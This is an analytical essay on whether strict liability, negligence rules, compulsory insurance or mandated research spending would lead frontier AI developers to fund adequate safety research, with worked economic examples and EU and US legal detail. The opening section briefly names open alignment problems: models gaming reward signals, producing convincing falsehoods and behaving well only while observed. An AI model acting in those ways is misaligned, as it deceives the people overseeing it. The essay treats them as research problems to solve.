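# Strict liability and mandated safety-research commitments for AI developers

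## Why might AI developers fund too little safety research?

Strict liability and mandated research spending could both make AI companies pay for research into the safety of their products. Strict liability makes a company pay for the harm its systems cause, but lets the company decide how much research is worth funding. Mandated spending sets the amount of research funding directly, as do voluntary pledges and earmarked charges. Both policies are meant to address the worry that frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) will spend less on safety than the public would want.

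"Too little" here means less than a society would choose if it counted everyone's costs and benefits, including those of people who never deal with the developer. A developer could spend a billion dollars a year on safety and still fall short by that measure.

### What the research covers

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. This is hard because developers train models with reward signals that usually capture only part of what they want, so a model can learn to satisfy the signal without doing what they intended. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton et al., 2024), a paper by 25 researchers in *Science*, sets out the main open problems. Developers need ways to oversee systems that can produce false but convincing output. They need models that behave predictably in situations absent from the training data, and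 methods for reading a model's inner workings (interpretability). They also need tests that a model can't pass by behaving well only while it is being observed.

Safety research includes alignment research as well as work on misuse, testing, monitoring and security. Capability research makes models more powerful, and the border between safety and capability research is blurry. A model that reliably follows instructions is safer and also sells better, so developers have a commercial reason to fund some alignment research whatever the law says. They may underfund other safety research because the developer that funds it gets little of the benefit.

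Bengio and colleagues cited estimates that only 1–3% of AI publications concerned safety, and called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on it. Neither figure establishes how much safety research is enough. Publication counts exclude research that companies don't publish, and the paper justifies the one-third share as comparable to spending on capabilities, without estimating what the extra research would achieve.

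### Who pays for it now

*An overview of the AI safety funding situation* quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that between $10 million and $50 million was spent on reducing AI risk in 2020. Philanthropy alone now gives many times that. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which the grant-making platform Manifund last updated on 1 November, lists thirteen funders whose expected giving for 2026 totals about $1.85 billion, compared with about $570 million in 2025. Both totals are rough because many entries are guesses, two funders have no figure for 2025, and some money is counted twice when one funder passes it to another. The totals cover training programmes and policy work as well as research.

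More than half of the 2026 money comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which draws mainly on the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building of $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and an expected total of more than $1 billion in 2026. The 2026 figure includes $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation under Geoffrey Irving. According to the July edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, all the big donors except the OpenAI Foundation had been in the field for a long time. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI, accounts for $250 million of the field's expected 2026 total, but by November it had not published a list of the safety-related grants it described in June.

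Government funding is harder to add up. According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023, as public bodies in Britain, Canada, Australia, the United States and the European Union began funding research. Philanthropic giving has since grown several times over, so it may well be the larger source again. The government programmes that Manifund describes are modest. Britain's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a pooled fund of over £27 million to which Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft also contribute. In the United States, AI Forge, a joint programme of the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation, is offering universities awards of about $1.5 million each.

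Developers' safety spending is the hardest to see from outside, but a rough estimate is possible for Anthropic. The research group Epoch AI, working from press reports, put the company's 2025 spending on research compute (the processing power of specialised chips, usually counted in chip-hours) at $4.1 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports the company's estimate that safety work took roughly 6% of this compute in one week of July 2026. If the share was the same in 2025, safety work used about $250 million of compute that year, not counting salaries. Because this calculation applies one week's share to the whole of an earlier year, only the order of magnitude deserves much trust.

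Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026). At that rate, a year's giving by Manifund's thirteen funders would cover about two and a half weeks of the company's spending. This gap doesn't prove that safety research is underfunded, because much of the spending goes on serving customers and safety research may not need as many chips. The argument that developers will fund too little safety research rests on their incentives.

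### Harm that falls on outsiders

If an AI system helps a terrorist build a bioweapon, most of the victims will have had no dealings with the company that trained it. Economists call this kind of harm a negative externality, a cost that an activity imposes on people who have no say in it and that whoever carries it out doesn't pay. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, the legal scholar Weil (2024) treats such externalities as the core policy problem of frontier AI.

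Suppose a research programme costs $50 million and would cut the chance of a $10 billion accident by one percentage point. The expected saving to society is 1% of $10 billion, or $100 million, which is more than the programme costs. But if the developer would bear only a tenth of the damage, through lost customers, harm to its reputation and whatever the courts already award, its own expected saving is only $10 million. A company that weighs only its own costs would not fund the programme.

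If safety research costs *c* and reduces the probability of an accident by *p*, and the accident would cause total harm *H*, society gains from the research whenever *p* × *H* is greater than *c*. A developer that bears a share *s* of the harm gains only when *s* × *p* × *H* is greater than *c*. The smaller *s* is, the more research the developer leaves unfunded even though society would gain from it.

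The textbook remedy is to make whoever creates the cost pay it. Weil argues that a tax does this well for carbon emissions, because the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide is fairly well understood, while nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular emitter. With AI, he thinks, nobody can say in advance how much risk a given decision inside a laboratory adds, so a tax on risk is hard to set, but when an AI system does cause harm, people are more likely to be able to trace it to that system and its developers. He therefore prefers liability, which makes developers pay after the harm occurs. In the example, liability pushes *s* towards one.

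### Findings that rivals can use for free

Now suppose the law makes every developer expect to pay in full for the harm it causes. Suppose also that there are four developers of equal size, and that a new research programme would produce a method that lowers each one's chance of causing a $10 billion accident by one percentage point. The method would cost $150 million to develop and would be worth $100 million to each developer, or $400 million in total. All four would be better off if they split the cost equally, but none has reason to pay for it alone.

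This is a knowledge spillover, the benefit that others get from research they did not pay for. If a developer publishes a technique for detecting deception in a model, for example, its competitors can use it for free. Keeping the technique secret doesn't help much, because the developer would still be paying $150 million for something worth $100 million to it, and its rivals' systems would stay as dangerous as before. Selling the technique is also hard, since a rival can't easily judge an idea before seeing it and has little reason to pay for it afterwards.

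Developers could pool money for safety research, and on a small scale they have. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading developers set up, established an AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with a little over $10 million. Manifund reports that the fund has named no new grantees in 2026 and appears to be winding down. This is only one fund, and the Forum's members also give to others, such as the Alignment Project, but the sums are tiny compared with what they spend on building models.

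Weil, who wants liability at the centre of AI policy, accepts that it doesn't solve this problem. He describes safety research as a separate public goods problem and suggests prizes, subsidies and direct government investment. *AI Security Tax Incentive*, a US proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would subsidise safety and security research through a 25% tax credit on spending above the previous year's level. Companies would have to publish their findings, with exceptions for security. The publication rule addresses the spillover directly by making the results available to rivals, but the credit may be too small. In the example above, a credit on the full $150 million would reduce the cost to $112.5 million, and each developer would still decline.

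Competition makes both problems worse. ARI complains that commercial pressure favours fast deployment over safety work, and Bengio and colleagues warn that careful developers risk falling behind rivals who accept more danger. Engineers and chips assigned to safety can't work on the next product, so in a tight race safety research costs a developer more than its accounts show. Weil suspects that race dynamics may be a separate market failure that the concepts of externalities and public goods don't fully describe.

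### The policies and what each one acts on

Liability comes in two main forms. Under negligence, people must pay for harm they cause only if they failed to take reasonable care. A shopper who slips on spilled milk can recover damages from the shop if the staff left the puddle there all afternoon, but probably not if the carton burst a few seconds earlier. Under strict liability, people must pay for harm they cause even if they took reasonable care. In many American states, a dog's owner must pay when it bites a visitor, even if the dog was on a lead and had never bitten anyone before.

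The direct mechanisms differ in who makes the decision and who does the research:

- A compute pledge is a company's voluntary promise to give a stated share of its compute to safety research. The best-known is OpenAI's promise of 20% in 2023.
- A spending mandate is a legal duty on a developer to spend a stated share of money or compute on safety research. The developer still picks the projects and employs the researchers.
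- A levy is a compulsory charge on developers whose proceeds pay for research done outside them. A public body or an independent fund decides what to buy with the money.

A safety-research mandate would set a minimum share for safety research, which a limit on capability research does not do. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that developers shift compute from capability research to other uses, including safety research. In its illustration, most of the freed compute goes to serving customers, which rises from 19% to 51% of the total, while research other than capabilities rises from 4% to 11%.

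Liability addresses the harm that falls on outsiders. It raises the share of the damage that the developer expects to pay for, which makes more safety research worth funding. It doesn't address spillovers, which is why the four developers in the example leave a valuable method undeveloped even though they face full liability. Direct funding addresses spillovers by setting how much money goes into research, whether or not any one company would find the research profitable. But a developer that has met its quota or paid its levy can still release a dangerous product and leave the public with most of the damage.

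When a company does safety research under a pledge or mandate, rivals and the public learn from it only if the company publishes. A fund financed by a levy can more easily ensure publication by making it a condition of every grant, though outside researchers may lack access to the most capable models. These approaches can also be combined. Bengio and colleagues call for both a fixed share of research budgets for safety and legal accountability for harms that developers could reasonably foresee and prevent, a standard closer to negligence than to strict liability.

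How far a government or the public can rely on any of these policies depends on three things. The first is whether the policy gets companies to fund safety research at all. A company won't change its budget because of damages it never expects to pay, and it can drop a pledge. The second is whether the money buys useful research, since a developer with a quota to fill can relabel ordinary product testing as safety work or count projects it would have funded anyway. The third is whether the policy can be enforced, which requires someone outside the company who can see a shortfall and has the power to act on it.

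## How would strict liability lead a developer to pay for safety research?

Under strict liability, a developer that expects to pay for every accident has a financial reason to prevent accidents, and it will spend on prevention until further prevention would cost more than it saves. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) sets out the standard economic model, in which a strictly liable party chooses the level of care that minimises the cost of care plus the harm it expects to cause.

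Suppose a developer's systems have a 10% chance each year of causing $20 billion of harm. Its expected damages are $2 billion a year. A research programme costing $0.5 billion would cut the chance to 5% and the expected damages to $1 billion. The developer funds the programme because it saves $1 billion, which is more than the programme costs. Spending another $0.5 billion would cut the chance only from 5% to 4% and save $0.2 billion, so the developer doesn't fund the additional research.

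If the developer could adjust its budget a dollar at a time, it would keep spending on research until the last dollar cut its expected damages by exactly a dollar. It would pick the spending *x* that minimises *x* + *p*(*x*) × *H*, where *p*(*x*) is the chance of an accident after spending *x* and *H* is the harm. If nobody outside the company gains from the research or could prevent the harm more cheaply, that *x* is also best for society. Much of the appeal of strict liability is that no regulator has to work out how much research is enough.

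Whether the research is worth funding depends on how long it stays useful. If the second programme kept the risk down for three years, it would save $0.6 billion and become worth funding. If the next generation of models made the findings obsolete within months, even the first programme might not be worth funding. The decision also depends on the developer's estimate of the risk. A company that puts the yearly risk at 1%, and expects research to halve it, expects to save only $100 million. Liability makes developers act on their own estimates of the danger, so a company that underestimates it will spend too little until an accident changes its estimate.

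### When negligence leaves research out

Suppose a court applying negligence considers a developer's testing before release, its monitoring and how quickly it responded to reports of trouble, but not its research. A developer that does well on all three owes nothing after an accident, whether the yearly risk was 10% or 5%. The $0.5 billion programme that was worth $1 billion under strict liability is therefore worth nothing in avoided damages, although the developer might still fund it to protect its reputation.

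Under a negligence rule, courts could define reasonable care more broadly. Shavell's *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992) analysed when liability leads people to find out how dangerous an activity is before deciding how careful to be. Some AI safety research provides this kind of information. A test for hidden flaws doesn't make a model safer, but it shows the developer whether the model needs an expensive safeguard. According to Bajtelsmit and Thistle's *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (2014), which restates and extends the analysis, Shavell found that strict liability leads people to gather the right amount of information. Negligence may or may not, depending on how courts define reasonable care.

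An invented example shows why the definition matters. A new model has a 20% chance of containing a hidden flaw. A flawed model has a 10% chance of causing a $20 billion accident, so its expected harm is $2 billion. A model without the flaw causes no harm. A $600 million filter would reduce the expected harm from a flawed model to $400 million.

Without a test, the developer does best to skip the filter, which would cost $600 million and prevent only $320 million of expected harm. The expected harm is then $400 million (a 20% chance of $2 billion). With a test, the developer buys the filter only if the model is flawed. This happens one time in five, and the $600 million filter then leaves $400 million of expected harm, so the average total is $200 million. Testing therefore saves society $200 million, before counting the price of the test.

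What the developer saves depends on the rule:

| Rule | Developer's expected cost without the test | With the test | Value of the test to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $400m | $200m | $200m |
| Negligence, judged by what the developer knew | $0 | $120m | −$120m |
| Negligence, judged by what a test would have shown | $400m | $120m | $280m |

Strict liability gives the developer the same incentive to test that society has. Under a negligence rule that judges the developer by what it actually knew, however, not testing is cheaper. A developer that doesn't test is justified in skipping the filter given what it knew, so it isn't negligent and pays nothing, while a developer that tests has a one-in-five chance of having to spend $600 million.

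If the court judges the developer by what a test would have shown, the developer's incentive to test is slightly too strong. Once it has tested and installed the filter, it isn't liable for the accidents that still happen, and victims bear the remaining $80 million of expected harm. The developer would therefore pay $250 million for a test that saves society only $200 million. Bajtelsmit and Thistle credit this finding, that negligence can encourage too much information-gathering, to a separate 1992 paper by Louis Kaplow and Shavell.

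Negligence encourages testing as well as strict liability does if the court expects a developer to know what a test would have shown only when the test was worth its price. In the example, the court would hold the developer to that knowledge if the test cost less than $200 million and excuse it otherwise. This is a difficult judgment, and strict liability doesn't require the court to make it. For a routine test of a known type of flaw, expert witnesses could probably estimate the cost and the likely result. For alignment research, the court might have to decide what a company would have discovered if it had spent another $500 million on a problem that nobody has solved.

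Insurance can weaken the incentive to test, even under strict liability. Bajtelsmit and Thistle consider a company that dislikes risk and can insure against its liability at a fair price. Before testing, it can buy cover at a premium that averages over safe and dangerous products. If it tests, its premium will rise or fall with the result, and it may prefer not to take that gamble. Bajtelsmit and Thistle don't consider this a failure of the rule, because they count the company's dislike of the gamble as a real loss, but it does mean less testing. A better insurance contract can remove the problem by charging every customer the same premium and giving those that test, find a danger and take extra care a rebate for the cost of that care. They assume that insurers can see how careful each customer is and that the company could pay the full damages itself. The assumption that the company dislikes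 risk also fits an individual or a small firm better than a large company whose shareholders can diversify their investments.

### Weil's case for strict liability

The difficulty of proving negligence is central to Weil's argument. Under ordinary American negligence law, an injured person has to identify a precaution, other than not building the system, that a reasonable developer would have taken and that would have prevented the injury. If nobody knows how to make an advanced model reliably pursue its developer's goals, there may be no such precaution. The developer then pays nothing for harms that better alignment research might have prevented.

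Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, considers a remedy that needs no new statute, which is to treat the training and deployment of advanced AI as an "abnormally dangerous activity". American courts have long applied this category to blasting with explosives. It covers uncommon activities that carry a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care. Whether AI fits is debatable. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, but many people use them, and a court might decide that such a widespread activity is no longer uncommon.

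Courts set liability rules only when a case reaches them, so a developer deciding on its research budget today has to guess what the rule will be. Weil therefore also discusses statutes that would establish strict liability before the first serious accident and require developers to carry insurance. An insurer that had to cover the damages would have its own reasons to question a developer's optimistic estimate of the risk. Because the worst accidents could cost more than any company or insurer can pay, he would add punitive damages in smaller cases.

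A common objection is that strict liability makes developers pay for the harm they do to outsiders but doesn't pay them for the benefits. If a model helps researchers find a new drug, most of the benefit goes to patients, and the developer may earn only a subscription fee. A company that pays for all the harm and collects a small part of the benefit might hold back a product worth having. This is a serious concern for everyday uses of AI, but a weaker reason to excuse a developer from paying for a disaster, since a government that wants more drug discovery can subsidise it directly.

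### What else a liable developer can do

A developer facing a large liability wants to reduce its expected damages, but patching faults that engineers already understand may be a cheaper way to do that than research. Suppose $100 million of patches would cut the yearly risk of the $20 billion accident from 10% to 6%, saving $800 million. If the $0.5 billion research programme would then cut the risk only from 6% to 4%, it would save $400 million, less than it costs, and the developer would drop it.

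If the benefits of both the patch and the research stay inside the company, dropping the research is also the right choice for society. But a patch usually fixes one company's product, while research may help every developer and carry over to later models. The developer counts only its own savings, so liability favours fixes that others can't use.

The developer could also withdraw the product. If the product in the original example, without the patches, earns $1.8 billion a year before damages, it loses money with $2 billion of expected damages. The research costs $0.5 billion and cuts expected damages to $1 billion, leaving a profit of $0.3 billion, so the developer funds it to keep the product on sale. If the product earns only $0.8 billion, it loses money even with the research, and the developer withdraws it. Liability then makes the public safer without producing any research. Delaying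 the release or restricting it to vetted customers works in a similar way.

Negligence gives a careful developer much less reason than strict liability does to limit how widely it sells a product, because a developer that has met the standard of care pays nothing for the accidents that remain. Hemel (2016) notes in *Tort Law as a Public Good* that, in the usual economic account, the choice between the two rules affects how much of a risky activity people undertake but not how carefully they do it. That account assumes everyone already knows which precautions are worth taking, an assumption that the argument about research does not make.

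A developer can also raise prices. Customers then pay for some of the risk and use the product less, but each use is as dangerous as before. It can hire lawyers, or write contracts that make its business customers responsible for accidents, which lowers its liability costs without necessarily making anyone safer. Higher spending on liability is therefore poor evidence of more safety research.

### Research that rivals would share

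Even full strict liability does not solve the spillover problem. Suppose four equal developers each face the 10% risk of a $20 billion accident, and a $2 billion research programme would halve the risk for all of them. Each would save only $1 billion in expected damages, so none would fund the programme alone, even though it would save the four of them $4 billion in total.

Hemel works through a similar case with tugboats. A tugboat owner who is strictly liable for lost cargo expects accidents to cost 10. A radio costs 7 and would cut that figure by either 9 or 1, with equal odds, and a study costing 2 would show which. The owner's expected total cost, including accidents, is 12 with the radio alone, 11 if the study comes first, and 10 with neither, so the owner does best to buy neither. But if 100 owners face the same question, the answer is worth 1 to each of them, or 100 in total, and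 the study still costs only 2. An association could collect 0.02 from each owner to fund it, but each owner would do better to stay out and learn the answer for free.

There are far fewer frontier developers than tugboat owners, and Hemel accepts that free-riding may matter less in an industry with one or a handful of firms. In the four-developer example, each company would gain from funding alone any programme that costs less than $1 billion, although it might still wait, hoping another will fund it. The shortfall is certain only for programmes that cost between $1 billion and $4 billion. With 100 firms and the same total benefit, that range would start at $40 million.

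Licensing could narrow the gap further. If the developer that funds the $2 billion programme can patent the resulting method and charge each of its three rivals $500 million, it collects $1.5 billion in fees and saves $1 billion in damages, which leaves it $0.5 billion ahead. Each rival gains the same amount. The rivals are willing to pay for the licence because they too are liable. A patent also makes the method easier to sell, since the owner can show it to a buyer without losing the right to charge for it.

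Patents suit some safety research better than others. A specific technique for filtering dangerous outputs might qualify. A general finding about how models come to deceive people probably wouldn't, because American and European patent law excludes discoveries and abstract ideas in themselves. Evidence that a promising method fails wouldn't qualify either, though it could save rivals a great deal of money. The owner of a valid patent may still struggle to prove that a rival used the method inside a private training run. And if a rival refuses to pay to use the method, its systems stay more dangerous than necessary. Publicly funded research, perhaps paid for by a levy, avoids that last problem because everyone can use the results.

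Lawsuits can produce knowledge that an industry lacks. In Hemel's example, nobody would spend 2 on studying radios before an accident, but a claimant suing for 1,000 afterwards has good reason to hire an expert. If the court publishes its conclusion, every other tugboat owner can use it. This is a modest point in favour of negligence, because a negligence court has to decide whether the precaution was worth taking and a strict-liability court usually doesn't. The point is modest partly because most cases settle before judgment, as Hemel says. Juries also may not explain their verdicts, and some verdicts are wrong. The knowledge also comes after somebody has been hurt, and it concerns precautions that someone has already thought of.

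### When the developer sells to other businesses

Frontier developers sell much of their output to companies that build products on their models. A travel agency might use a model to answer customers' questions and suffer when the model gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses this example in a mathematical model of an AI supply chain in which one developer supplies several competing businesses.

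The developer first decides how much to invest in safety, then bargains with each business over the price of access. The businesses choose how much safety training to add for their own purposes, and then compete for customers. The starting assumption is that only the downstream businesses pay for accidents. The developer still invests in safety, because a safer model saves its customers money and so it can charge them a higher fee. But bargaining gives it only part of that saving, so it may invest less than would be best for the industry as a whole. The businesses together generally invest more than would maximise the industry's profit, because each wants lower accident costs than its rivals.

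In an appendix, Tsoy makes the developer liable for accidents too. Accidents then cost the supply chain more, so preventing them saves more. But the extra cost also makes the product less profitable, which shrinks the business that safety spending protects. The net effect depends on how much of the new damages safety training could avoid.

In a simplified form of the model, safety investment rises and falls with the profit margin multiplied by the avoidable cost of accidents. In an invented example, the margin is 50 cents per unit sold and the avoidable accident cost is 2 cents, which multiply to 100. If new liability adds 2 cents of avoidable cost and 5 cents of unavoidable cost, the avoidable cost rises to 4 cents and the unavoidable cost lowers the margin to 45 cents. The result is 180, so investment goes up. If liability instead adds half a cent of avoidable cost and 15 cents of unavoidable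 cost, the result is 35 × 2.5, or 87.5, and investment goes down. Liability for harm that nobody yet knows how to prevent could therefore reduce this kind of safety spending.

In the model, moving an existing liability from the businesses to the developer changes only the developer's fees, which rise by enough to cover the damages. Safety investment and profits stay the same. Strict liability therefore does the most good where it makes the industry pay for harm that victims now bear themselves. Which company in the chain pays matters less, at least while the companies can bargain freely and can all afford the damages.

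These results have little bearing on alignment research or disasters. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and analyzes only smaller errors that become predictably rarer as a developer adds safety-training data. In the model, developers invest by doing more of a known kind of training, whereas alignment researchers look for methods that don't exist yet. A breakthrough could make unavoidable harm avoidable, but the model can't represent the value of that. The model also assumes that the downstream businesses are alike and that AI doesn't drive any of them out of the market.

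### Where strict liability applies now

The European Union has gone furthest, with a revised Product Liability Directive that explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused their injury, but not that the developer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely. The developer of a defective model can be liable even when another company has built the model into its own product.

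The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of personal data files. Businesses can't sue under it for lost profits, so it mostly wouldn't cover a failure that halted trading on a stock exchange.

The most important provision for research is the development-risk defence, which covers undiscoverable defects. A developer escapes liability if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge didn't allow anyone to discover the defect, either at release or while the product remained under its control. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, regardless of what the developer knew. A developer therefore can't protect itself by neglecting to read the literature, and it has good reason to run every test the field has already devised.

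A developer has much less reason to devise new methods of detecting defects than to use existing ones. If no existing method can detect a certain kind of deception in a model, the developer can argue that the defect was undiscoverable. If it then invents and publishes such a method, neither it nor its rivals can use that defence for future products. As under the negligence rule in the table, ignorance is the cheaper choice, but here the whole field remains ignorant. For the unsolved problems in alignment, the directive may therefore come close to removing the incentive that strict liability is supposed to create.

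Two features limit the damage. Many developers run their models on their own servers and keep updating them, so a model may remain under the developer's control for years. During that time, the developer can lose the defence if somebody discovers how to find the fault, which gives the developer a reason to follow new research and repair old models. Member states may also remove the defence for particular types of product if they can show that the public interest requires it, and they may keep existing exclusions. Finland and Luxembourg excluded the defence entirely under the previous directive, so the EU could tolerate a stricter rule for AI.

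A separate EU proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made negligence claims over AI easier to prove. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

The United States has no general strict-liability statute for AI, and the rules differ between states. Most states apply strict liability to manufacturing defects, such as a bottle that leaves the factory cracked. For a faulty design, many courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have been safer, which brings the test close to negligence. A misaligned model is much more like a faulty design than a manufacturing defect. Courts haven't settled whether AI software counts as a product, although in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product-liability claims over the design of Character.AI's chatbot app to proceed.

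Several American lawmakers have tried to change this. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers in federal court, though some claims would still depend on whether the developer took reasonable care. A Rhode Island bill from the same year came closer to Weil's proposal. It would have made developers strictly liable for injuries to people who weren't using the model, if the same conduct by a human would have been a legal wrong. Neither bill had become law by the end of 2025, and the federal one lapses on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it.

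California did enact a narrower law, AB 316, which took effect in January 2026. It bars companies that develop, modify or use AI from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. The injured person must still prove the rest of the case, including negligence if the claim requires it.

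## When does the threat of liability fail, and can it be repaired?

Strict liability motivates a developer to fund safety research only to the extent that the developer expects to pay damages. That expectation is weakest for the worst AI disasters, which could cost more than any company owns or leave no court to hear the case. Even after a smaller accident, victims may be unable to prove what caused the harm. Damages may also come due too late to affect this year's budget, and executives may not believe the company will ever have to pay them.

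### Damages larger than the company

Suppose a developer's systems have a 1% chance each year of causing a disaster that costs $5 trillion, and $5 billion of research would cut the chance to 0.8%. The research would prevent $10 billion of expected harm (0.2% of $5 trillion), twice what it costs. But if the developer is worth $500 billion, that is the most its owners can lose. The research would save them only $1 billion, by cutting their expected loss from $5 billion to $4 billion, so they have no financial reason to fund it. The company would have to be worth $2.5 trillion for its owners to break even on the research.

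Economists call such a company judgment-proof because it can't pay the full damages a court could award. The part it can't pay doesn't deter it. Liability gives the company even less incentive to do research that would make the disaster smaller. A safeguard that cut the damage from $5 trillion to $1 trillion would prevent $40 billion of expected harm a year but save the owners nothing, since they would lose the whole company either way. A company that caused harm on this scale might well collapse even without a lawsuit, in which case liability adds little to its existing incentive to prevent the harm.

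In a 1986 article, Shavell showed that judgment-proof parties take too little care, do too much of the risky activity and have little reason to buy insurance. He also found that negligence can work better than strict liability for such parties. Under strict liability, the $5 billion programme saves the developer only $1 billion, because the developer still pays if the disaster happens. If a court would instead excuse any developer that had done the research, doing it would remove the whole $5 billion expected loss, and a developer worth slightly more than $500 billion would fund it. But the developer would have to know beforehand which research the court would expect, and nobody can tell it that for unsolved problems in alignment.

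How many developers are judgment-proof depends on the size of the accident. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asked which of them could pay $20 billion, roughly the most he thinks commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could, but many start-ups couldn't. He was unsure about OpenAI, which investors then valued at $300 billion but whose assets were mostly staff and ideas that creditors can't easily sell. He concluded, to his own surprise, that judgment-proofness wasn't the industry's main problem. That is plausible for a $20 billion accident, especially as OpenAI and Anthropic have grown since, but it doesn't hold for a $5 trillion one.

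### Making developers buy insurance

One repair is to require developers to carry insurance that covers harm they couldn't pay for themselves. Suppose a start-up worth $2 billion could cause a $22 billion accident. Research that cut the yearly chance of the accident by 0.2 percentage points would prevent $44 million of expected harm a year, but it would save the uninsured owners only $4 million. If the start-up had to carry $20 billion of cover, at a premium equal to the expected payout, the research would also cut its premium by $40 million, so the owners would gain as much from the research as society does.

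The start-up has little reason to insure against damages it would never pay, so the law has to require it to buy insurance. Trout cites studies of environmental liability that found strong evidence of the judgment-proof problem, and one of them found that compulsory insurance helped.

For the $5 trillion disaster, however, $20 billion of cover would add only $40 million to the $1 billion that the research was already worth to the developer. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil said that insurance policies tend to top out at around $10 billion, although his own paper had assumed a limit of $1 trillion. He would start with a low limit and let developers prove that they could insure more.

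A more basic objection is that good research may not lower a developer's premium. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff argue from the record of cyber insurance that insurers will struggle to judge how dangerous a particular AI company is. They expect premiums to depend on cruder measures, such as a company's size and the industries it serves. A developer that funds research would then pay the same premium as a similar one that doesn't. Since the insurer would pay for accidents, the developer could have less incentive to fund research than if it were uninsured.

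Trout replies that insurers can also refuse cover to companies that don't take specified precautions, as cyber insurers do with multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login). Even a crude premium makes a risky business more expensive to expand. This is a good answer where a safeguard already exists, but an insurer can't require one that nobody has invented.

An insurer could pay for the research, and Trout designed his proposed insurance mandate partly for that purpose. It would apply only to the few companies at the frontier and only to named catastrophes, with at least about $2 billion of cover each. Insurers told him they would probably refuse to offer much more than $500 million. He would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, and threaten to force commercial insurers into a joint pool if the developers didn't. He would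 also bar developers from using a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because a captive would be unlikely to challenge the parent's view of the risk. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in AI insurance, though it didn't fund the article.

A mutual would have a reason to pay for findings that all its members could use, because it would cover all their accidents. Whether it did so would depend on how much cover it provided. In the earlier example, four developers each faced a 10% chance of a $20 billion accident, and a $2 billion research programme would have halved that chance for all of them. A mutual that insured each developer for the full $20 billion could expect to save $4 billion in claims, so it would fund the programme. With $2 billion of cover each, it could expect to save only $400 million and would not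 fund it.

The liability rule also affects what a single insurer covering the whole industry would do. Trout points out that in negligence cases, courts tend to compare a company's conduct with normal practice in its industry. The insurer could therefore keep its bills down by helping every customer meet the existing standard, and might avoid research that would raise it. Strict liability removes that incentive because the insurer pays for an accident whether or not its customer met the standard.

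### What insurers cover now

Insurers are moving away from large AI risks. Since January 2026, standard wording from the Insurance Services Office, which drafts policy forms for American insurers, has let them exclude generative AI from general liability policies. WR Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance have filed their own exclusions. American regulators have approved over 80% of such forms, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report by researchers and insurance companies.

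The trade press reports that the trend is continuing. In July, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reported that insurers were preparing to exclude AI risk. By November, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) described exclusions spreading through both general and professional liability policies. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026), from the think tank CSIS, proposes four government measures to strengthen the market.

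Many older policies still cover some AI losses because they don't mention AI. Trout and colleagues estimate that in March 2026 more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was "silent" in this way. Insurers haven't priced this exposure, and a court might have to interpret the policies. A few insurers sell policies written specifically for AI failures, with limits of up to $50 million. That might cover a chatbot's false promises to customers, but it is 0.25% of the $20 billion in the start-up example.

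Catastrophes are mostly uninsured. Trout found in 2025 that existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and that they limit what the insurer pays for any single claim. Insurers generally want losses to be accidental, the worst case to have a limit and the premium to be affordable, conditions that *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) takes from Baruch Berliner's 1982 list. A disaster caused by advanced AI could easily fail the second condition.

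Anthropic has likewise warned prospective investors that a catastrophic incident could exceed what insurers can cover (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). The company's insurance had not fully paid for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. A law that immediately required $20 billion of cover would therefore effectively ban many companies, unless the government also helped create an insurer to provide it.

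### The nuclear precedent

The United States faced a similar insurance shortage when private companies began building nuclear power plants. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, claims over a reactor accident go to the plant operator's insurance even if a supplier was at fault. Victims of a serious release of radiation don't have to prove carelessness, and the law caps the total they can recover. Each operator now buys about $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors must contribute, up to a combined total of roughly $16 billion.

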